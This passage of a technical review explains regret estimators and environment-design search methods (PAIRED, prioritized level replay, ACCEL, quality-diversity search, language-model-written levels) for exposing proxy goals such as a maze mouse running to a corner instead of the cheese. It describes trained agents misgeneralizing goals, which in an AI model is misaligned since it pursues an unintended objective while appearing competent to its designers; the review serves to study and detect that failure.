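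Their *max-latest* estimator doesn't need such a solver. It replaces the best possible return with the highest return recorded in that level at any point in training, and again subtracts the agent's recent average. This works only if some attempt came close to the best possible return, which is unlikely by chance in their key-and-chest game.

An older estimator, *MaxMC* (maximum Monte Carlo), uses the same recorded maximum but subtracts predicted return instead of the agent's recent average. The predictions come from the value network, a second network that many training methods use to predict how much return is still to come from each state. MaxMC averages the difference between the recorded maximum and these predictions over the episode.

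PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with unsupervised environment design, trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the first. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first agent's.

*Positive value loss* relies on the value network alone. Write *v*(s) for its prediction in state s. The prediction error at step *t* is

δₜ = rₜ + γ*v*(sₜ₊₁) − *v*(sₜ)

which is positive when the step went better than predicted. For each step, the estimator adds up the current and later errors, multiplying an error *j* steps ahead by (γλ)ʲ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. It replaces negative sums with 0 and averages the results over the episode. When λ is 1, each sum is simply the return that followed minus the return predicted.

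Positive value loss is therefore high in levels where the agent did better than the network predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is an odd way to find difficult levels, where agents tend to do worse than predicted. MaxMC has a similar problem, since it requires at least one good attempt. In practice, both estimators favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time.

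In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) split regret into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value, and argue that positive value loss captures only the first. They add a term for how badly a learned model predicts the next state, and combine this with a measure of how much training in one level helps in others. Their method solved 22% more held-out mazes than the strongest existing method after the same number of training updates. It is unclear whether the extra term would help to find proxy goals. Moving the cheese does not change how the mouse moves, so the term would rise only if the cheese's unusual position made the next observation harder to predict.

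Mead and colleagues propose *Maximised Negative Advantage*, which looks for moments when the agent was in a better position than its final result suggests. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. After eight steps the mouse is close to the cheese and the prediction has risen to 0.95, but then the mouse turns away. If the predictions are right and the maze has no randomness, some policy can achieve a return of at least 0.999⁸ × 0.95, or about 0.94, by taking the same eight steps and then doing as well as the network predicts. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.64. The full estimator averages many such comparisons over different stretches of the episode, then sets the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level.

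Mead and colleagues compared the estimators in grid mazes, some with a locked door and a key. The agent could usually ignore both, but in a small share of levels the door blocked the only way to the goal. Prioritized level replay, which trains on a stored collection of high-scoring levels, performed very poorly in these mazes with positive value loss or MaxMC and much better with the new estimator. Training on levels with high learnability also performed poorly. The mazes that require the key are like distinguishing levels in that they are rare and easy for a search to overlook. However, an agent that cannot use a key lacks a skill and has not necessarily learned a proxy goal.

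The ranking of the scores changes with the task. Koprulu and colleagues trained driving agents on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 traffic scenarios, and no score was best at every scale. MaxMC was the most reliable of the regret estimators, while the scores based on success rates did especially well with 80,000 scenarios. These comparisons, like those by Mead and Cho and their colleagues, measure how well or how quickly agents learn a task, so a score that does well in them can still miss proxy goals.

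### The blind spot for levels the agent always fails

Several of these scores are flawed because they give 0 to a level in which the agent pursues the proxy on every attempt.

The mouse that always runs to the corner has a true regret of 0.991, but a search can miss this if no attempt in that maze has ever reached the cheese. The highest recorded return and the recent average are then both 0, so max-latest gives 0 − 0 = 0. The success rate is also 0, so learnability is 0 × 1 = 0. Maximised Negative Advantage gives 0 because the agent has never solved the maze. A search that used the failure rate but set it to 0 whenever every attempt failed would also miss the maze.

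MaxMC can do even worse, ranking the level below the impossible maze. Suppose the value network has learned to associate heading for the corner with cheese, and predicts a return of about 0.99 throughout the episode. The level then scores about 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, while the impossible maze scores 0 if the network correctly predicts a return of 0 there. With λ = 1, positive value loss is 0 unless the network predicts a negative return, because a return of 0 is otherwise never better than predicted. With a smaller λ, it can be positive if the predictions increase during the episode, but this depends on quirks in the predictions.

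The blind spot comes from trying to avoid impossible levels. If an agent always fails a level, its attempts cannot show whether the level is impossible. Mead and colleagues set the scores of such levels to 0 because the value network may overestimate the return on an unsolvable level, which would give that level a high score. Without that rule, their estimator could give the corner maze a high score, since the network predicted that the mouse would get the cheese and it did not. But it could give the maze with the walled-off cheese a high score for the same reason.

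During training, it makes some sense to ignore levels where the agent never receives a reward, because it has little to learn from them and may learn faster where it sometimes succeeds. But a tester with a frozen agent has reason to look for these levels, because an agent that reliably runs to the corner and ignores reachable cheese is the clearest evidence of a proxy goal that a search could find.

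A single lucky success raises max-latest a lot but barely changes learnability. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese by luck in 1% of its attempts. Once one success is recorded, max-latest rises from 0 to roughly 0.98, while learnability is only 0.0099, far below its peak of 0.25. The chance of recording at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100, so running more attempts in each level makes max-latest less likely to stay at 0.

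In training, the record can also include attempts by earlier versions of the agent, which may have reached the cheese by chance before the agent learned the proxy goal. A tester who has only the frozen agent lacks those earlier attempts. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state and the level has no randomness, every attempt earns the same return. The maximum then equals the average, so max-latest is 0 in every level, however well the agent does.

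One value-based score can avoid the blind spot. Koprulu and colleagues tested a variant of positive value loss that takes the absolute value of each sum, so results that are worse than predicted also raise the score. A maze would score highly if the mouse failed to get the cheese its value network predicted. But an impossible maze would also score highly if the network made the same mistake there, and the score falls to 0 if the network learns to predict the failure. In the driving experiments, levels with high scores tended to have more collisions, but with 1,000 scenarios this score was the least useful one for training.

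Oracle-latest has no blind spot because it gets the best return from a solver instead of the agent's past attempts. Where no solver exists, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does with its antagonist. An antagonist that reaches the cheese would give the corner maze its full score of 0.991. But if the antagonist has learned the same proxy, both agents run to the corner and earn 0, so the estimated regret is also 0. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, but the risk is plausible because both agents learn from the same reward. The antagonist can expose the proxy only if it reaches the cheese in some mazes where the agent ignores it.

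## How do the search methods generate and choose environments?

A search also needs a way to produce levels, because a score can only rank levels the program has already run. PAIRED trains a neural network to build levels. Prioritized level replay keeps the highest-scoring levels from many random ones, and ACCEL does the same but also edits the levels it keeps. Quality-diversity search keeps the highest-scoring level of each kind.

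One maze from Cheese in the Corner can illustrate all the search methods. The mouse starts near the middle. The cheese is 10 steps away, so the best possible return is 0.991. The top left corner is 12 steps away in the other direction, and a mouse that has learned the corner proxy runs there and earns 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran prioritized level replay and ACCEL on this game. For the other methods, the examples apply each method's published procedure to the same maze.

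### PAIRED: a network that builds levels

PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is the second agent used to estimate its regret. The adversary is a third network, which also learns by reinforcement learning. Its actions consist of placing objects. In the procedure of Dennis and colleagues, one cycle would go like this:

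1. The adversary starts with an empty grid. It places the mouse, then the cheese, then one wall at a time until it has used up its budget of walls. At each step it receives the unfinished maze, the step number and some random numbers that help to vary the design.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the finished maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Suppose the antagonist takes the shortest path to the cheese at least once, while the protagonist gets the cheese in one attempt out of four, for a return of 0.98. The estimate is 0.991 − 0.245, or about 0.75.
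4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Training updates all three networks, and the adversary builds a new maze.

The adversary gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. If the cheese were 100 steps away instead of 10, the antagonist's best return would be 0.906 instead of 0.991. The mazes therefore tend to start simple and get harder as the protagonist improves.

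In PAIRED, an adversary builds the levels instead of drawing them from the designer's training mix. An untrained adversary puts the cheese in more or less random squares, so most of its early mazes would already be distinguishing, as long as the designer has made the cheese's position a free parameter. The risk is that the adversary later settles on a narrow range of designs. If it kept putting the cheese in one part of the maze, it could even teach the protagonist a new proxy.

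Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist, acting together, cannot raise its regret. Training isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and in practice it often fails. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, attribute this to the difficulty of the adversary's task. The adversary must set more than 169 parameters to build a maze but receives only a single reward, which gives little indication of which placements mattered. The protagonist and antagonist also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing now.

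They describe two ways training fails. In mazes, the adversary's choices became too predictable too early, and it built sparser and sparser mazes from which the protagonist learned little. In a car-racing game, the adversary found simple tracks on which the antagonist happened to do better, and the protagonist never caught up. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

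To fix the first problem, Mediratta and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping choices varied. To fix the second, they trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's action probabilities as well as to earn reward. They trained agents on mazes with 25 walls and tested them in 12 unfamiliar mazes. Agents trained with the original PAIRED solved 24% on average. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and the bonus and imitation together raised it to 59%, close to the 64% for prioritized level replay. Imitation alone reduced it to 18%.

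Imitation could correct a proxy goal or spread it. If the antagonist goes to the cheese and the protagonist goes to the corner, copying the antagonist would teach the protagonist the true goal. Mediratta and colleagues also tried having each agent imitate the other, which worked best in the racing game. But imitation in both directions could spread a proxy from the protagonist to the antagonist, and the antagonist could then no longer expose it.

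### Prioritized level replay: keeping the best random levels

Prioritized level replay has no network that builds levels. It draws them from an ordinary level generator and stores the ones with the highest scores in a *buffer*. The version used for minimizing regret comes from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, who call it robust prioritized level replay. With the settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a cycle has these steps:

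1. The program decides at random whether to try new mazes or replay old ones. It replays about a third of the time.
2. If it tries new ones, it draws 256 mazes from the training mix and runs the agent in them, without letting the agent learn.
3. It estimates the agent's regret in each maze. Mazes where the mouse takes the shortest path to cheese in the corner score about 0. The example maze, with its displaced cheese, should score 0.991.
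4. It keeps the 4,096 highest-scoring mazes found so far and discards the rest.
5. If it replays, it draws mazes from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their scores. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the displaced cheese, the regret in that maze falls and other mazes can push it out of the buffer.

The example maze scores 0.991 in step 3 only if the regret estimator has no blind spot for levels that the agent always fails.

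*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of choosing level *i* for replay:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · wᵢ / Σw + ρ · aᵢ / Σa, where wᵢ = (1 / rankᵢ)^(1/β)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1, and aᵢ is the age of the level's score. A smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly, while ρ sets how much age counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both to 0.1. The weight wᵢ is then 1 divided by the tenth power of the rank, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The age term gives the other levels a chance of being chosen and keeps the program from relying on scores from a much earlier version of the agent.

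Replay can give an agent more training on a rare level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents on about 6,100 batches with every method. Replay tries about two new batches for each one it trains on, or some 3.1 million new mazes in all. If 1 in 10,000 has displaced cheese, replay tries about 310 such mazes. Training on random levels would use about 156, once each, whereas replay can return to the same maze for as long as its regret stays high.

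The original version of prioritized level replay also trained the agent on new levels. Jiang and colleagues stopped this for a theoretical reason. If the agent trains on replayed levels with probability *p* and on random ones otherwise, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible by up to 2(1 − *p*) times the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and *p* is 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes this gap. On 20 copies of Formula One tracks, the new version also did significantly better than the original, although its agent learned from only half as much driving.

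Random generation with good selection was a strong competitor to a trained adversary. In the maze experiments by Jiang and colleagues, agents trained with replay for under 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. But replay can only choose from mazes the generator produces, so if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, replay never finds a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

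### ACCEL: editing the levels worth keeping

ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, uses the same kind of buffer but also makes altered copies of the levels it replays. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. Suppose the example maze is already in the buffer:

1. The program selects the maze for replay and trains the agent on it.
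2. It copies the maze and makes a series of random edits to the copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 12 edits, each of which added or removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting square.
3. It runs the agent in the edited maze without letting it learn, and estimates the regret.
4. It adds the edited maze to the buffer if its regret is high enough. Later cycles can replay and edit this maze too.

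The program also sometimes tries new random mazes, as in prioritized level replay. In their own maze experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues started with empty rooms and let the edits make them more complex.

ACCEL relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. This is reasonable once the search has a maze with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse will usually still run to the corner after a few walls change, so ACCEL can edit one rare maze into many that expose the proxy.

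The assumption is less helpful for finding the first such maze. When the cheese is in the corner, regret is close to 0. One edit that moves the cheese off the mouse's path can raise regret to 0.99, but no earlier rise in regret guides the search to that edit, so ACCEL has to find it by chance. This is easy if many of the edits move the cheese, but much harder if exposing a proxy takes several specific changes at once. If no edit can move the cheese, the generator has to produce the first such maze.

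Parker-Holder and colleagues compared the methods on 12 unfamiliar mazes. ACCEL agents solved 88% on average, compared with 71% for prioritized level replay, 62% for domain randomization and 39% for the original PAIRED. To check that editing caused ACCEL's advantage, they replaced the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones. In that shorter experiment, the success rate fell from 79% to 58%. The researchers did not test whether the agents had learned proxy goals.

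Editing can also fill the buffer with levels descended from the same few ancestors. In a game where the agent crosses a grid with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with one of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, far more of the highest-regret levels descended from ten ancestors, and the agent trained on that buffer did worse in test levels. They suggest that larger level spaces may require a method that actively promotes diversity.

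### Quality-diversity search: the best level of each kind

Quality-diversity search requires a *descriptor*, a measurement that places each level in one of many cells. Levels then compete only with others in the same cell. The best known version is MAP-Elites. For Cheese in the Corner, the descriptor could be the square where the mouse is when the episode ends, which gives up to 169 cells, and the score could be regret. A cycle then looks like this:

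1. The program runs the mouse in some random mazes and puts each maze in the cell for the mouse's final square. If several mazes belong in one cell, it keeps the one with the highest regret.
2. It picks a maze from this archive and edits a copy.
3. It runs the mouse in the copy and records the regret and the final square.
4. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its current maze has lower regret.

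In the example maze, the mouse ends up in the top left corner with a regret of 0.991, so the maze would replace one in which the mouse collected cheese from that corner with no regret. A maze in which the mouse gets stuck in the bottom right would go in a different cell and stay there even if its regret were lower.

This matters when an agent has learned more than one proxy. Suppose the mouse usually runs to the corner, but follows the right-hand wall when the corner is out of reach. Following the wall might bring it to the cheese in 60 steps instead of 10, for a regret of about 0.05. A buffer of the 4,096 highest-regret mazes would contain only mazes where the mouse ran to the corner, because the level space contains far more than 4,096 of these. In the archive, the corner mazes compete for one cell. The mazes where the mouse followed the wall go in the cells for mazes where it found the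 cheese, and some of them can stay in the archive.

A search during training has another way to find the second proxy, which is following the wall. As the agent learns to stop running to the corner, regret falls in the mazes that expose that behavior, and the mazes where it follows the wall can move up the list. A frozen agent keeps running to the corner, so the mazes that expose the first proxy stay at the top throughout the search.

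However, the descriptor has to put mazes that expose different proxies in different cells. If the cells depended on the cheese's position instead of the mouse's final square, both kinds of maze would compete in the same cells, and those exposing the corner proxy would usually win. Researchers can choose a descriptor without guessing the proxy, but they have to decide which differences in levels or behaviour might be important.

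*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) is an early example with frozen agents, which landed a spacecraft, controlled a two-legged walking robot or drove a taxi on a grid. Each search ran 5,000 tests and sorted the results by a descriptor into a 50-by-50 grid of cells. For the spacecraft, the descriptor was its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For the taxi, it was the number of actions taken to pick up the passenger and then to drop them off.

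In each cell, the search kept the level where the agent earned the lowest total reward. This can favour impossible levels, although the walking robot's obstacles were far enough apart for an optimal policy to get past them. Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with *novelty search*, which looks only for new behaviour, and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that favours levels leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. The table gives the number of distinct failing levels each method found, relative to random testing.

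| Environment | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Spacecraft | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing for the spacecraft, but the two methods did not differ significantly for the robot or the taxi. The final states of the spacecraft's failed landings were also up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then hit the same edge of the landscape. The archive may therefore have recorded one underlying fault many times.

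The choice of descriptor also affected how many failures the search found. Across four descriptors for the walking robot, MAP-Elites found about 11% to 30% more failures than random testing, while novelty search found between 20% fewer and 90% more. MAP-Elites is therefore the safer choice when a tester has little idea which descriptor will work. But the failures in these experiments were crashes, falls and illegal moves, and the researchers did not check whether any agent was pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

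### Levels written by language models

The methods so far vary parameters that a designer has chosen. A language model can instead write the environment's code, as in the 2026 system by Mitsides and colleagues, called DiCode. Its programs can change the starting layout, the rules and the goal of the game Craftax, while the underlying game engine stays the same. Each program produces a new layout in every episode, so what Mitsides and colleagues call a level is closer to a level generator. A cycle has five steps:

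1. The system picks a parent program from an archive. The agent must succeed in it at least half the time, and in any programs already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. Among those that qualify, programs with higher learnability are more likely to be picked.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent along with the agent's success rates there and in the main game. It describes a new level in words.
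3. In a second step, the language model turns the description into Python code, with some existing programs as examples.
4. The agent plays briefly in the result. The system discards programs that crash and does not try to repair them, because repairs cost more computation than they were worth.
5. The agent trains on a mixture of new programs, archived ones and the main game, which always gets 20% of the training. The system then updates the success rates in the archive.

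Agents trained this way earned an average return 17% higher than those trained with the best competing method. They also had some success in late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won.

For Cheese in the Corner, a language model could write a version with the cheese behind the mouse, with two pieces of cheese, or with a door that closes after a few steps. Nobody would have to define a parameter for each change first, although the model could still change only what the programming interface allows. This could let the search find more proxies. But language models learn from what people have written, so they may propose the same tests that people would and miss the same proxies.

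DiCode's rule for choosing parent environments would have to change before it could search for proxies. If the mouse always runs to the corner in a maze, its success rate there is 0, so DiCode would never build on that maze. The maze's learnability would also be 0, which would rank it last for replay.

### Searching with a frozen agent

All of these methods can be used to test a frozen agent, but some change more than others.

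| Method | What it requires besides a score | What changes when the agent is frozen | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | A second agent and a way to build levels step by step | The protagonist stops learning, while the adversary and antagonist continue | A network that builds levels, and an antagonist that may solve them |
| Prioritized level replay | A level generator | Replay no longer trains the agent | A list of the highest-scoring levels |
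| ACCEL | Starting levels and an edit rule | Training stops, while editing and selection continue | A list of high-scoring levels, often closely related |
| Quality-diversity search | Starting levels, an edit rule and a descriptor | Nothing, if the agent was already fixed | The highest-scoring level found in each cell |
| Levels written as code | A language model and a programming interface | Training stops, and the rule for choosing parents has to change | Programs, with descriptions in words |

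Prioritized level replay loses the most when the agent is not learning, because its main advantage in training is that the agent can learn repeatedly from a rare level. It then amounts to testing random levels and keeping a list of the worst results, so it finds the first distinguishing level no faster than random testing does. ACCEL is no faster at finding the first one either, but it can then search similar levels for more.

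PAIRED should become somewhat more stable, since one of the two agents no longer changes and so cannot fall behind because of a bad sequence of training levels. The adversary could still settle on a narrow range of designs, which would give a tester many versions of a single failure.

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used quality-diversity search to estimate the regret of a frozen agent. They tested TiZero, which had learned simulated football over 45 days of training. Each level specified the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, and the search edited levels by shifting these positions at random. The archive sorted levels into 160 cells by where on the pitch the ball started.

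The regret estimates used 51 *reference policies*: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple built-in bots. A goal for a team counted as 1 and a goal against it as −1. Estimated regret was the reference policy's result against TiZero minus TiZero's result against itself from the same starting positions. The archive had a separate set of cells for each reference policy, so every level in it was paired with a policy to compare with TiZero.

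A reference policy only has to do better than the agent in some level, even if it is weaker overall. The difference in performance is a lower bound on the agent's regret in that level. In about 90% of the levels in the final archive, a reference policy that was weaker overall outperformed TiZero. TiZero's mistakes included passing to players who were clearly offside and shooting into its own goal. The researchers also ran a search that filled the same archive with new random levels instead of edited ones. It kept up with the search that edited levels at first but then fell behind, which suggests that editing helped here as it did in ACCEL.

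Saved versions of an agent could also help identify solvable levels that the frozen agent always fails. An early version of the mouse might still wander into the cheese. If it reached the cheese in 30% of attempts, with an average return of 0.95 on those attempts, its overall return would be 0.285. The finished mouse earns 0, so its regret must be at least 0.285, which would be enough to distinguish the maze from an impossible one. But if every saved version also runs to the corner, the tester needs another reference policy, such as a shortest-path program or a person playing the game.

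A long search also picks up levels where the agent was merely unlucky. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese on 80% of its attempts in every maze, and the program tries each maze four times. The mouse would fail all four attempts in about 0.16% of mazes, so a search of 100,000 mazes would wrongly report about 160 as mazes where it always fails. During training, replay corrects such errors by running the agent in the same levels again. A tester with a frozen agent can also rerun it in each reported level, which takes little computation because the list is short.

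## How well does regret-based search find levels that expose a known proxy?

The main evidence that a search can find levels that expose a proxy comes from training runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In three maze games with known proxies, they made such levels as rare as one in 100,000, then compared agents trained with a search to agents trained on random levels. The search usually helped, often a great deal, but in one game a search with a poor regret estimator did worse than training on random levels.

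### Three games with a known proxy

Each game has two level generators. One produces levels that are all or nearly all non-distinguishing, and the other produces mostly distinguishing ones.

| Game | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing generator | Distinguishing generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese always in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese always on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently |
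| Keys and Chests | Collect keys for their own sake | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses up one key and earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. Without a key, the mouse can walk over a chest but cannot open it. The episode ends when the mouse has opened three chests, the most that either kind of level allows, or after 128 steps.

With three keys and ten chests, the mouse needs every key, so an agent that overvalues keys behaves much like one that values only chests. With ten keys and three chests, seven keys are useless. A mouse that collects them all first might reach each chest 60 steps late, which lowers the chest's value by about 6%. If time runs out, the mouse loses the remaining chests.

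Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate distinguishing from non-distinguishing levels more roughly here than in the cheese games. They classify a level by its number of keys and chests, so a level with ten keys counts as distinguishing even if all the keys lie on the shortest route to the chests.

The researchers mixed the two generators to control α, the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix. They tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison.

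### Training and testing the agents

For each mix, they trained agents with domain randomization and with two search methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. They ran each search method with oracle-latest, which uses the exact best return in a level, and with max-latest, which uses the best recorded return, giving four variants to compare with domain randomization. They did not test PAIRED or a search for levels with high learnability.

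Each agent trained for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers trained eight agents per setting in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests, each with a different random seed.

All the methods learned from the same number of steps, but the searches also ran the agent in candidate levels without training on them. For each batch of training levels, prioritized level replay tried about two new batches, while ACCEL tried about one new batch and one edited batch, so both ran the agent for about three times as many steps as domain randomization. In the cheese games, a run with a search took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

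After training, the researchers tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. They ran it for 512 steps in each level, enough for at least four episodes, and averaged the returns. Some mazes in the cheese games are unsolvable, so even a perfect agent would not average close to 1. The scores of the agents trained with α at 1 are a more realistic estimate of the highest possible score. Low scores could reflect a lack of skill, but a separate check of the agents' returns under the proxy goal suggests that the agents score low mostly because they pursue the proxy.

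### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomization needed a share of about 10% to prevent goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

In Cheese in the Corner, all four search methods produced agents that went to the cheese when the share was 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. In the other two games, search methods also prevented goal misgeneralization at some shares where domain randomization did not.

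ACCEL with exact regret was the best combination, succeeding in all three games at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, one in 100,000, the generator produces very few distinguishing levels. In the cheese games, ACCEL would draw one about every 390 new batches, or about 16 in the whole run. The search had to get enough training out of those few levels to change what the agent learned.

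Prioritized level replay draws about twice as many new levels as ACCEL, so it would draw about 31 distinguishing ones. But it cannot make altered copies of them, and it generally needed a higher share of distinguishing levels than ACCEL did. Prioritized level replay with max-latest was the least robust search method overall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that robustness generally improves with a more flexible adversary and a more accurate regret estimator.

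When α is 0, the generator never produces a distinguishing level. The edits that ACCEL used in the main experiments could not create one either, so no search method could find one.

### How far the adversary raised the share

A search can prevent goal misgeneralization only if the adversary raises the share of distinguishing levels in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded this share among the levels the adversary chose, but they published the results as curves on a logarithmic scale and did not state the values.

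The adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them in every case except Keys and Chests with max-latest. The proportion of distinguishing levels among its choices fell as α fell, because an adversary can select or copy them only after it has found some. This explains why most of the search methods stopped working below a certain α.

In the successful runs at the lowest α, the adversary probably increased the share of distinguishing levels by a very large factor. Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner. If ACCEL's agents needed a similar share, the adversary had to increase it about 10,000-fold. This estimate is rough because an adversary also controls which distinguishing levels the agent sees and when, so a smaller share might be enough.

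Selection alone would be unlikely to produce such an increase. Even if prioritized level replay kept all 31 of its distinguishing mazes, they would fill less than 1% of its buffer of 4,096. They could make up about 12% of a training batch of 256 if the program chose each of them once, but it would not have found them all until near the end of the run. It could exceed that share only by repeating mazes within a batch. ACCEL can make copies with different walls as soon as it finds its first distinguishing maze.

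### Why search did harm in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. The estimator is probably the cause, because ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in the same game at every positive share.

Max-latest misses regret in levels where the agent has never done well. An agent is unlikely to open three chests quickly by chance when the maze contains only three, but lucky attempts are much more common when it contains ten. The following invented numbers illustrate the effect for an agent that wastes time on spare keys.

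| Level | Best possible return | Best recorded return | Recent average | Oracle-latest | Max-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The agent loses far more return in the first level, and oracle-latest ranks that level higher. But max-latest gives the first level a score of almost 0, because the agent has never opened more than one chest there. The adversary therefore favors the second level, which does little to discourage the proxy.

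ACCEL makes the problem worse by editing the levels it selects. The edits in the main experiments left the numbers of keys and chests unchanged, so every edited copy of the second level still had three keys and ten chests. Domain randomization keeps supplying distinguishing levels at the rate α, while an adversary that relies on biased regret estimates can push their share below α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage here, and that biased estimates harmed it even more than they harmed prioritized level replay.

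The older MaxMC estimator would have a further problem in this game. Mead and colleagues note that it works only where the reward comes at the final step. MaxMC compares the highest return for a whole episode with the value network's predictions of the remaining return. Once the mouse has opened two of three chests, the prediction drops to about 1, while the recorded maximum may be close to 3, so the estimated gap is large even if the mouse has played perfectly. Max-latest avoids this error because it compares returns for whole episodes, so the failure in Keys and Chests must have another cause.

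Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or constructing rare situations in which another agent pursues the wrong goal. The result in Keys and Chests implies that this holds only if the adversary's score is accurate. With a biased score, a more capable adversary may just become better at finding the wrong levels.

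### Which edits let a search start from nothing

The main version of ACCEL, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call *identity*, makes 12 edits to each copy of a level, but none can move the level from one class to the other.

The researchers compared this version with three others. *Constant* and *binomial* both include edits that put the cheese on a random square with probability α and in the corner otherwise. *Unrestricted* always moves the cheese to a random square. The table gives the approximate chance that the cheese is outside the corner in an edited copy.

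| Version | The 12 edits | If the cheese was in the corner | If the cheese was elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None affects the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 11 that leave the cheese alone, then one reset | α | α |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of being a reset | 0.65α | 0.35 + 0.65α |
| Unrestricted | 11 that leave the cheese alone, then one move to a random square | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

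Identity did better than constant, and binomial came in between. At these low shares, multiplying the distinguishing levels that the generator supplies helps more than a tiny chance of creating new ones. Identity cannot create distinguishing levels, but it keeps the cheese in place, so it can turn one rare find into many similar mazes. If α is 0.0001, constant creates a distinguishing level in only about 1 of 10,000 copies, and it puts the cheese back in the corner almost every time it copies a maze that was already distinguishing.

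If α is 0, the first three versions never produce a distinguishing level. The unrestricted version still filled its buffer with distinguishing levels, with either regret estimator. ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization even though the generator had supplied none.

These experiments come closest to a search without knowledge of the proxy, but the edits in Keys and Chests still depended on it. The unrestricted edit chose at random between three keys with ten chests and ten keys with three chests, the same two combinations that the generators used. A designer with no proxy in mind might well let the cheese move anywhere in a maze, but would have no reason to choose these combinations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try an edit that added or removed one key or chest at a time, which would be a fairer test.

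They also left out two combinations, constant with exact regret in Cheese on a Dish and constant with max-latest in Keys and Chests. In Keys and Chests, binomial with max-latest did as badly as identity had, so occasional resets did not overcome the biased estimates.

### Longer training

The searches used about three times as much experience as domain randomization, which may have given them an unfair advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested whether longer training would close the gap in Cheese on a Dish, the game in which domain randomization had done best. They trained agents on random levels for 1,500 million steps and agents with a search for 500 million, and tested them every 100 million steps.

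With a share of 1 in 1,000, the agents trained on random levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. This fits the theory, in which longer training brings the policy closer to optimal, so it can lose less reward by pursuing a proxy. But extra training helped less as the share fell. After 1,500 million steps, domain randomization still had not matched what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million.

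The number of distinguishing levels each method encounters cannot explain this difference. If 1 in 10,000 levels is distinguishing, domain randomization would train on about 1,170 of them in 1,500 million steps, and prioritized level replay would come across about 310 in 200 million steps. But prioritized level replay can reuse the ones it finds and put many of them in one batch.

### A more visible dish and a narrower range of mazes

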